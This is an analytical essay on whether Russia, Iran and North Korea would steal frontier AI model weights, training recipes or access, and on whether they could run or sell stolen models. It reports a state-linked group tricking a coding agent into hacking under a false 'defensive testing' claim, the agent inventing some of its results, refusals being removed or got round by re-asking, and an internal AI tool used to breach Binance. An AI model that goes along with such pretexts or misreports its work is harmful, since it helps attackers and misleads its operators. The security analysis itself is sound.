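# How Much of a Threat Russia, Iran and North Korea Pose to Frontier AI Labs

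## What an attacker could take, and what makes a state a threat

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their models write software, find flaws in existing software and answer expert questions in the sciences, so both governments and commercial rivals have reasons to want them. Discussion of who might steal from the labs or sabotage them usually starts with China. Russia, Iran and North Korea come next, often as a group, although they differ in what they want and what they can do. All three run intelligence services that break into foreign computer networks, and Western governments have for years blamed them for spying, theft and destructive attacks. Whether that record makes them dangerous to an AI lab depends on what the lab has to lose and what each state would gain by taking it.

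### Weights, recipes and access

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of AI theft on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

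The developer also loses control of a stolen model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains that the developer can no longer monitor what users ask for, and that a thief can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. The defender's main advantage is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to detect than the theft of a memo.

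RAND counted 38 ways to get at model weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job applicants, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts RAND consulted worried about insiders. Nevo gives an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the lab is 98% sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 2% is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes each employee's honesty is independent of the others'. Still, it explains why labs try to cut the number of people with full access before they try more elaborate defenses. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a foreign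 state.

Recipes are the methods and know-how for training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, calls them algorithmic insights. They include new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. They are more valuable than they may seem. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months through better methods alone.

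A recipe is spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, so it can't be protected by locking away a single file. Some of the best recipes are short enough to pass on in a conversation or read off a screen. For this reason, the 20 specialists who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about human intelligence (recruiting, bribing or drawing out people who know things). They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees, so a state would not need elite hackers to learn something from a careless lab.

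Stolen weights can be used at once, but a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. For them, it can improve every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have had a working model, but could have made any language model they were able to train far more usable. A state without the means to train large models might still sell a recipe to one that has them. The advantage can be brief, since other researchers may discover the same idea within weeks.

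The third asset is model access, the ability to use a model through its developer's service. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's position from 2023 that outsiders reach its most capable models through an online interface, while the weights and source code "remain controlled". An attacker can get access with an account opened under a real or false name, or with one stolen from a paying customer. The developer can still log requests, refuse them and close the account, which it can't do when weights leak.

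Access is also the asset with the firmest evidence of use by states. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses in which AI companies describe state-associated groups using AI tools to help with cyber operations. The companies are describing use of their own services, and each sees only its own customers. Access can also become a means of theft. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. RAND lists this among the attacks on weights, although the attacker never obtains the original file. Open-weight models do not need to be stolen, because anyone may download their weights.

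### Intent, capacity and opportunity

Whether a government is a threat depends on more than the value of what it could steal. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, describes the "threat triangle" that security staff use to assess an adversary: capability, opportunity and intent. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, count opportunity as part of capability, along with resources, skill and knowledge. They define intent by the goals an adversary seeks, the consequences it hopes to avoid and the strength of its desire. For AI labs it is more useful to keep opportunity separate, because it is the part that a lab can do most to reduce.

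Intent is whether a state wants a given asset or effect enough to spend effort and accept risk for it. Capacity is the people, money, tools and access that the state can bring to one operation. RAND grades capacity on five levels, from a lone amateur to a top-priority operation by a leading state. Opportunity is a weakness at the target that the state can exploit, such as a flaw in its software, an indebted employee or a careless supplier. If any one of the three is close to zero, the state poses little threat, even if the other two are high.

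A state that is able to break into an AI lab poses little threat if it doesn't intend to. Britain, for example, could probably break into a Californian AI company, since its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is among the most skilled in the world. But British officials can get much of what they want from the labs by agreement, and getting caught stealing would damage relations with the United States, Britain's closest ally.

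North Korea was in the opposite position in the summer of 2023, when it wanted a spy satellite but could not yet launch one. Launches failed in May and August, so for the time being its neighbours had little to fear from such a satellite. The third attempt succeeded in November, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Because a state can gain a capacity within six months, as North Korea did, any judgment that a state lacks one should be dated.

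The SolarWinds break-in, which began in 2019, is an unusually clear example of the difference between opportunity and intent. It was a supply-chain compromise, meaning that the attackers tampered with something their victims relied on, in this case updates to widely used network software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that about 18,000 organisations installed the tampered update, which gave the attackers a hidden way in. The attackers were interested enough to plant further malicious software in just over 200 of these organisations (roughly one in ninety), including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and they directed each of those intrusions by hand.

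An attacker's ability to use what it steals also matters, mainly because it affects intent. A government with few advanced chips has less reason to take risks to steal a training recipe than to steal a finished model, and perhaps less reason to steal either than to pay a few dollars a month for an account.

### The services and their groups

Several agencies in each country carry out this kind of work, and outsiders know them mostly through the hacking groups that investigators link to them. The table gives the most important names. Microsoft publishes a long list matching its names for such groups with those used by other companies, but it gives only a country for each group. The links to particular agencies rest on public attributions, mostly by Western governments.

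| Service | Group | Microsoft's name |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: SVR (foreign intelligence) | Cozy Bear, APT29 | Midnight Blizzard |
| Russia: GRU (military intelligence) | Fancy Bear, APT28 | Forest Blizzard |
| Russia: GRU | Sandworm, APT44 | Seashell Blizzard |
| Russia: FSB (domestic security, with operations abroad) | Turla | Secret Blizzard |
| Iran: Revolutionary Guards (armed force parallel to the army) | Charming Kitten, APT35 | Mint Sandstorm |
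| Iran: Ministry of Intelligence | MuddyWater | Mango Sandstorm |
| North Korea: Reconnaissance General Bureau | Lazarus | Diamond Sleet |
| North Korea: Reconnaissance General Bureau | Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet |
| North Korea: Reconnaissance General Bureau | UNC1069, BlueNoroff | Sapphire Sleet |
| North Korea: Reconnaissance General Bureau | TraderTraitor | No entry under this name |

Companies give the same group different names because each sees different victims and draws its own boundaries between groups. Microsoft names groups after weather (Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, Typhoon for China), while the security company CrowdStrike names them after animals. The boundaries do not always match. For example, Microsoft lists CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima as another name for four separate Sleet groups.

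The FBI uses the name TraderTraitor for a set of North Korean thefts, but Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds* treats it as another name for both Lazarus and APT38. Many journalists use "Lazarus" for North Korean hackers in general. Reports about differently named groups may therefore describe the same people, so the number of names attached to a country is a poor guide to how many hackers it has.

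The North Korean bureau may have a new name, though the older one is still more common. In September 2025 a senior party official in Pyongyang referred for the first time to a General Reconnaissance Information Bureau. The Korea Times reported that South Korea's unification ministry presumes this is the old bureau with a larger intelligence role. Daily NK, a news site that relies on sources inside North Korea, describes it as a merger of satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence.

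### How investigators name a culprit

Attribution means judging who carried out an attack. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and only the legal kind helps to establish that a state has broken international law. Technical attribution usually comes first. Investigators compare the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the attackers' habits with those of earlier cases. Intelligence agencies can add evidence from intercepted messages and informants.

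In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators work on three levels, and tend to become less certain as they move through them: how the intrusion happened, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who ordered it and why. Forensic traces may settle how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that analysts test against whatever else they know. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, notes that identifying the party ultimately responsible for an intrusion raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. For example, a hacker in Moscow may not be working for the Russian government.

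Attackers add to the difficulty with false flags, which are planted clues that point to somebody else. The Cipher Brief notes that such clues can succeed without fooling intelligence services, which have other sources, if they make the public doubt the accusation.

Careful analysts therefore state how confident they are in their findings. On the scale used by the security company Sophos, high confidence means several good sources, few gaps and few assumptions, but not certainty. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Microsoft gives a new group a provisional "Storm" number until it has high confidence about who is behind it. Governments disclose less. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, found in 2023 that only some official accusations mention evidence and few state a level of confidence.

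Rid and Buchanan observe that a victim who sees no damage may not pay for an investigation. Quietly copying a file does no visible damage. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of hidden thefts either.

Claims about state hackers rest on different kinds of evidence. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The theft is a documented event, because public ledgers record where the money went. The FBI then announced that North Korea was responsible, as Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025) reported. That attribution is an official assessment, based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

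Such assessments tend to sound more certain as others repeat them. New Kerala's *US Intel Warns* quotes the 2026 judgment of US intelligence agencies that North Korea "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025. Fortune (2026) gave the same figure without the "probably".

An analyst's inference goes beyond both the event and the assessment. According to the FBI's account in Fortune, the Bybit thieves got in through the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform the exchange used. AI labs also depend on outside software, so an analyst could reasonably infer that the same hackers have the capacity to try the same route into a lab. That inference doesn't establish whether the weights would be as easy to reach as the exchange's funds were, or whether North Korea wants them.

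## Stealing a model to use it

The most direct reason to steal a frontier model is to use it. For Russia, Iran or North Korea, this makes sense only if five things are true of the same model at the same time: the model does something the state needs, the state can't get it legally, the state has the computers to run a copy, no free model is nearly as good, and the advantage lasts long enough to justify the effort and risk. If any of these is false, the case for stealing the model to use it fails, though the state may still have other reasons to steal it, such as to sell it.

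### What the model would be for

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), most known misuse of AI models before 2025 was help with familiar work: more convincing phishing messages, faster writing of malicious software, translation, and research on targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious misuse, a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had convinced the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, then left an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to the agent. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's results by hand because it sometimes invented them.

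All three states do work that a stolen model could speed up. Russia is at war in Ukraine and spies on the governments that support Kyiv, so its services have a lot of stolen and intercepted text to sort and constantly need new ways into foreign networks. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency for the state, and a model that found software flaws faster could bring in money directly. Iran spies on Israel, its Arab neighbours and its own exiles, often by tricking people into giving up their passwords. These needs are inferred from what the services already do, not from any known order to steal a model.

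Much of this work doesn't need the best model. A mid-range model can translate an intercepted email or write a plausible job offer. The best models stand out on harder tasks, such as finding an unreported flaw in widely used software. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Hacking is therefore the most plausible reason for any of the three countries to want a frontier model rather than a mid-range one. Russia has the longest record of the three in operations that depend on such flaws.

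### Legal access and false accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are majority-owned from countries not on its list, wherever they are based. American sanctions add a legal barrier, which is nearly total for Iran and North Korea.

The US government can restrict access further. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning. The order changed less for Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already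 had no legal access.

State-linked groups can also gain illegal access to a model without stealing it, by using a false or stolen account, and AI companies have already found such groups among their users. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 ran its whole campaign through the company's service, although Anthropic does not serve China. A North Korean who holds a remote programming job under a false name needs only an ordinary account with a model that writes good code, and an Iranian team that writes phishing messages needs little more.

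A private copy of a model is much more useful than an account for working with secret material and for tasks that the developer blocks. Russian officers, for example, are unlikely to paste stolen NATO documents into an American company's service, because that would reveal what Russia had taken. But the copy does not have to be stolen, because a downloaded open-weight model is just as private.

### What it takes to run a copy

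A thief needs computers with enough memory to hold the model. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each, takes up one terabyte. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least two servers. The remaining 280 gigabytes hold the text that the model is working on. TechSpot reported that Dell servers of this type cost about $260,000 each in 2024, so two would cost about $520,000 before any smuggler's markup. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need five such servers at the same precision.

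If the pair of servers produces 5,000 tokens a second across many requests at once, a plausible but assumed rate, it produces 432 million tokens a day. That is enough for more than 4,000 analysts who use 100,000 tokens each. Hacking without human help uses far more tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the assumed rate, one copy could make about four such attempts a day. A chatbot for 20 million people, each using 20,000 tokens a day, would need more than 900 copies.

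| Use | Copies | Servers | Cost of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts in one intelligence service | 1 | 2 | $520,000 |
| Forty long hacking attempts a day | 10 | 20 | $5.2 million |
| A chatbot for 20 million people | about 930 | about 1,850 | about $480 million |

A public chatbot would also reveal the theft, because the developer could ask it questions and compare the answers with those of the original model. A spy agency can avoid this by keeping its copy private.

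Training a successor costs far more than either. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year. If that rate has held since GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million, a leading model in 2026 costs about $600 million to $3.3 billion. The chips also have to work together in one place for weeks or months, which makes them harder to hide than two servers in a cabinet.

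Russia has enough chips to run a stolen model for its spies but far too few to compete with the labs. Its supercomputers date from before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and run on older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026), and the country makes no advanced chips. Smuggling and unofficial imports filled part of the gap for a while. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2024) used trade data to trace 1,111 advanced Dell servers that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent to Russia between April and August 2024. At eight chips a server, that is almost 8,900 chips, enough to run about 555 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

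That supply has since shrunk. Shipments of AI servers through unofficial channels fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery now takes six months instead of two, according to figures from the Russian firm Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Even tens of servers would be enough for the first row of the table many times over, and perhaps for the second, but not nearly enough for the third.

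The Russian government's own decisions point to the same shortage. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because Russia has none of its own, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026). German Gref, who runs Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops Russia's GigaChat model, went to China in May to discuss advanced Chinese chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. After Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. Sberbank still released new versions of GigaChat in November, so Russia has engineers who could set up a stolen model.

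Smugglers have brought far more computing power into China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the total by the end of 2025 was equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is more than seventy times the number of chips in the Indian shipments, and roughly the computing power the American lab xAI had at the time.

Public evidence about AI chips in Iran and North Korea is too thin for even a rough count. Both governments say they want AI. In March 2025, Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform built on open-source software. The same month, North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The North Korean group Kimsuky has also reportedly run AI tools on its own machines. None of this is evidence that either country has a large cluster of AI chips,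 but a small one is more plausible because both have spent decades buying embargoed equipment through front companies.

They could also rent the chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost about $1,150 a day, or $420,000 a year. North Korea could easily afford that if it stole anywhere near the $2 billion in cryptocurrency that US agencies say it stole in 2025. But the owner of a rented machine, or a foreign intelligence agency, might notice a stolen model running on it. Overall, Russia can almost certainly run a copy for its own services, and North Korea and Iran probably can on a small scale. Iran and North Korea seem unable to serve a whole country or train a successor, and Russia could do either only with models well below the frontier.

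### What a thief gains over a free model

The strongest objection to the argument that these states would steal a model to use it is that Chinese companies give away models almost as good as the frontier labs' own. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, and must weigh that against the cost of the operation and the risk of being caught.

The best open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been only 64 days when Kimi's weights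 were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than any single measurement. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

Open models lag further behind in hacking, where a thief would have most to gain. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI study, published by Barry in October 2026, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in mid-2026 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The results agree fairly well, given that the two organisations used different tests.

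Free models also lack most of the restrictions that a thief would want to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI ran into occasional refusals from V4-Pro and got past them by asking again. Both models also cost less to use than Claude. At advertised prices, one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

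Open-weight models are also good enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns known so far have not needed attacks this sophisticated. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

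The objection is close to decisive for Iran, whose hackers often rely on deceiving people. It is also strong for North Korea, whose largest theft, from Bybit, began with a software developer's laptop. Free models can already help with that kind of approach. The objection is weakest for Russia, whose best intelligence services attack well-defended governments and could make more use of flaws that only the strongest models find.

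A model that is only months behind the best can still be much less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In one part, models had to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of success is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models managed this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

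The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, which made the comparison unfair to Kimi K3 for an ordinary customer but appropriate for a thief, who would also run the stolen model without those safeguards. A weakness of the test is that nobody was defending the simulated network. The test also predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a newer free model may have closed some of the gap.

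### Unreleased and restricted models

Defenders of the own-use argument can reply that a serious thief would target an unreleased model rather than one already on sale. Labs test new models internally before releasing them, and withhold some. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a lab used a model internally for, say, six months before launch, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of nine. Outsiders rarely know how long this internal use lasts.

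Labs restrict some of the models that are best at hacking. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warned that the short lag it had measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's October result does not settle this, because six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around when the jumps happened. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

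For a restricted model, two of the five premises become much stronger. A false account is little use if the developer serves only a short list of vetted partners, and there is no free substitute until an open model catches up. But restrictions can be short-lived. By December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was on public sale, six months after the order that took Anthropic's two best models off the market. A restricted model may also be harder to steal, because fewer people and machines have access to it.

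RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that how long a lead has to last depends on the threat. If the worry is economic competition between countries, it matters that better models soon replace the stolen one, although the thief might still end up years ahead of where it would have been. This matters very little if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, because the stolen copy stays just as dangerous when its developer releases a better one.

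Hacking falls between these cases. Suppose a state steals a model with a nine-month lead and needs two months to copy it, move it and set it up. It then has seven months to look for flaws that others can't yet find, and each one stays useful until somebody repairs it. But the developer and its partners can search the same software with the same model, so defenders will already be fixing many of the flaws the thief finds, and the thief benefits mainly where repairs are slow.

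Once a lab discovers a theft, it will tighten its security, so a state may get only one good chance and has reason to wait for a model worth the risk. This matters most for Russia, which has the clearest use for a restricted hacking model and the chips to run it. North Korea could use one similarly, and a few months' lead might be enough for several large thefts. Iran has less to gain unless its hackers start to rely on undiscovered flaws.

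The supply of free models could also stop. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people commonly assume. A downloaded copy keeps working, but future models depend on decisions by companies in Beijing and Hangzhou and by the Chinese government. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights, the gain from stealing a closed model would grow with every new release.

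### Recipes

A state that wants to build its own models would look for training recipes rather than weights. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues equate with a threefold gain in effective computing power each year. So a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as many chips, or three times as long, to train an equally good model.

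Russia's shortage of chips is a bigger handicap than its old methods. The Indian shipments brought it almost 8,900 chips, while xAI had the equivalent of about 660,000 by the end of 2025. If Russian researchers were a year behind in their methods, a complete set of stolen recipes would remove a threefold disadvantage but leave a more than seventyfold disadvantage in chips. Russia has other chips, but even ten times the number in the Indian shipments would give it only about a seventh of what xAI had. Putin told a Moscow conference in November that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks, and stolen recipes would not relieve any of these shortages.

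Some recipes need far less computing power. Techniques for improving a model after its main training could work on a downloaded Chinese model, and methods for running models more efficiently would be most useful to a country with few chips. Russia could probably use both, since its engineers already maintain GigaChat. Iran might be able to use them on a small scale, since its national platform already builds on open-source software. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so a state that steals a model to run it may learn something about how to improve others.

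The most valuable recipes are still those for training large models from scratch, and there is no public sign that Iran or North Korea can do that near the frontier. Such a recipe would be useful to them mainly to pass on, most obviously to China, which has the chips and researchers to use it.

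## North Korea's need for money and whether AI assets can be sold

North Korea might steal a frontier model to sell it. Its hackers already earn money for the state, which is rare among government hackers. Whether they would target a model depends on how easily they could turn it into money, compared with the cryptocurrency they usually steal.

### How hacking became state income

Between 2006 and 2017 the UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile programmes. The later ones banned most of the country's legal exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and required other governments to send North Korean labourers home. The state still needed foreign currency for fuel, machinery and weapons parts. Stealing cryptocurrency suited it because a thief can move coins across borders without a bank, and sanctions work largely through banks.

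Russia ended the UN's monitoring of these sanctions in 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the team draws on member governments, private intelligence companies and open sources. All 11 governments oppose North Korea's weapons programmes, so their figures need an outside check. Companies that trace cryptocurrency on public ledgers also put the total for 2025 at about $2 billion.

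The team found that North Korea stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Most of the 2025 money came from Bybit. The US State Department later added $400 million to the 2025 figure, bringing it to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In its annual threat assessment in March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave a more cautious estimate of at least $1 billion a year for the weapons programmes from cryptocurrency heists and other financial crimes.

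The total for 2026 is already far higher. Investigators or the victims blame North Korea for three thefts that add up to about $7 billion: KelpDAO in April, Bitget in the autumn and Binance in October. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, according to figures from the tracing company Chainalysis in Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

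These totals are what victims lost, and North Korea keeps less. Michael Barnhart, a researcher of North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that the TraderTraitor group quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that somebody freezes the coins. No outsider has published the launderers' rates, so how much North Korea receives is uncertain.

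Ransomware is a smaller source of income for North Korea. It is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, often while threatening to publish stolen data. The US threat assessment warns that North Korean hackers are expanding these attacks, but it doesn't give a separate figure for the income.

In the IT worker scheme, North Korean programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay to the state. This income is steadier than the proceeds of theft but much smaller per person. Assuming each worker earned $100,000 a year, it would take 34,000 of them a year to earn what the Binance thieves kept out of reach of the authorities. The scheme also puts North Koreans inside companies that hackers might not be able to break into.

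### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit and about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. Two days later the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible", as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it.

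Three tracing companies had already blamed North Korea. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that the companies recognise the country's hackers by how they fund their wallets, make test transfers and launder what they steal. Elliptic, one of the companies, linked a wallet that received Binance's coins to the earlier theft from Bitget. This evidence makes the attribution stronger than it would be if it rested on an official statement alone.

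Binance published its own account on 3 November. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the operation began in June, when an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September they contacted another engineer through a job site, put him through two interviews and persuaded him to download a test assignment containing malware onto his work computer.

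On 20 October the hackers used that computer to reach an AI tool that Binance had built for its staff. They used the tool to take over the machines of two engineers on the wallet team, and on one machine they found a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the credential to start the theft. The first big withdrawals took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

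Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more of the company's machines than it should have. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. The thieves used the tool to reach the wallets and had no apparent interest in the tool itself. They could use agents the same way at an AI lab, where agents also work on internal systems.

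By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the money, leaving about $3.4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs expects the laundering to take months or even years, but says in AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) that cashing out even a fraction would be a windfall for North Korea.

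### Finding a buyer for a stolen model

North Korea doesn't always need to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for cash. White notes that the sanctions monitors found it has used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Nobody will accept a stolen model as payment for such goods, so North Korea would have to find a buyer for the model or use it to make money.

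Few buyers could make good use of the weights. A Western lab that bought them would risk prosecution and struggle to hide the purchase from its own engineers. Chinese labs have the chips and the staff, and Russia could run a copy for its spies. But both already have free models that are only months behind the best closed ones, so they would pay what a few months' lead is worth, not the hundreds of millions of dollars that training may have cost. A Chinese buyer could also push the price down, knowing that Pyongyang had hardly anyone else to sell to.

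The buyer would want proof that the weights were real. The seller could let the buyer send questions to the model and compare its answers with those from the developer's public service. But a swindler with a stolen account could pass that test by forwarding each question to the developer and returning the answer. If the model were unreleased, the buyer could only check whether it solved problems that other models couldn't.

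The most reliable test is to run the file on the buyer's own machines, but a buyer who has the file no longer needs to pay. A criminal escrow service could hold the payment during the test. White lists one such service among the channels that North Korea uses to cash out stolen coins. Using one would reduce the risk of fraud for both sides, but another party would then know about the theft and might want a copy.

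The price of a stolen model would fall quickly after the first sale. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so both North Korea and the buyer could sell it again the next day. A careful buyer would not pay much for exclusivity. Competition between several sellers would push the price towards the cost of copying and delivering the file, and the developer's next release would reduce the model's value further. North Korea would probably earn most of its money from the first sale, and would have only a few months to make that sale.

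Training recipes are easier to carry but harder to sell. A buyer can't judge a new training method without seeing it, and a competent engineer who has seen it may no longer need to buy it. A full test could also require an expensive training run. A seller with a record of supplying good material could get around this problem, but North Korea has no known record of selling AI secrets. Its best customer would probably be a government that already trusted it for other reasons.

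### Extorting the developer

The developer is the only buyer that could easily verify stolen weights, because it could compare a small piece of the file with its own copy and know within minutes whether the extortion threat was real. It might also pay more to keep the weights secret than any rival would pay to get them, especially if the model were unreleased or good at hacking.

The thief, though, would be selling a promise to delete the file. The developer can't verify that the thief has kept no copy, and a thief who has been paid once has a strong incentive to demand more. American sanctions also make it illegal for a US company to pay North Korea, so the hackers would have to pose as ordinary criminals. If the company suspected who they were, its lawyers would tell it not to pay.

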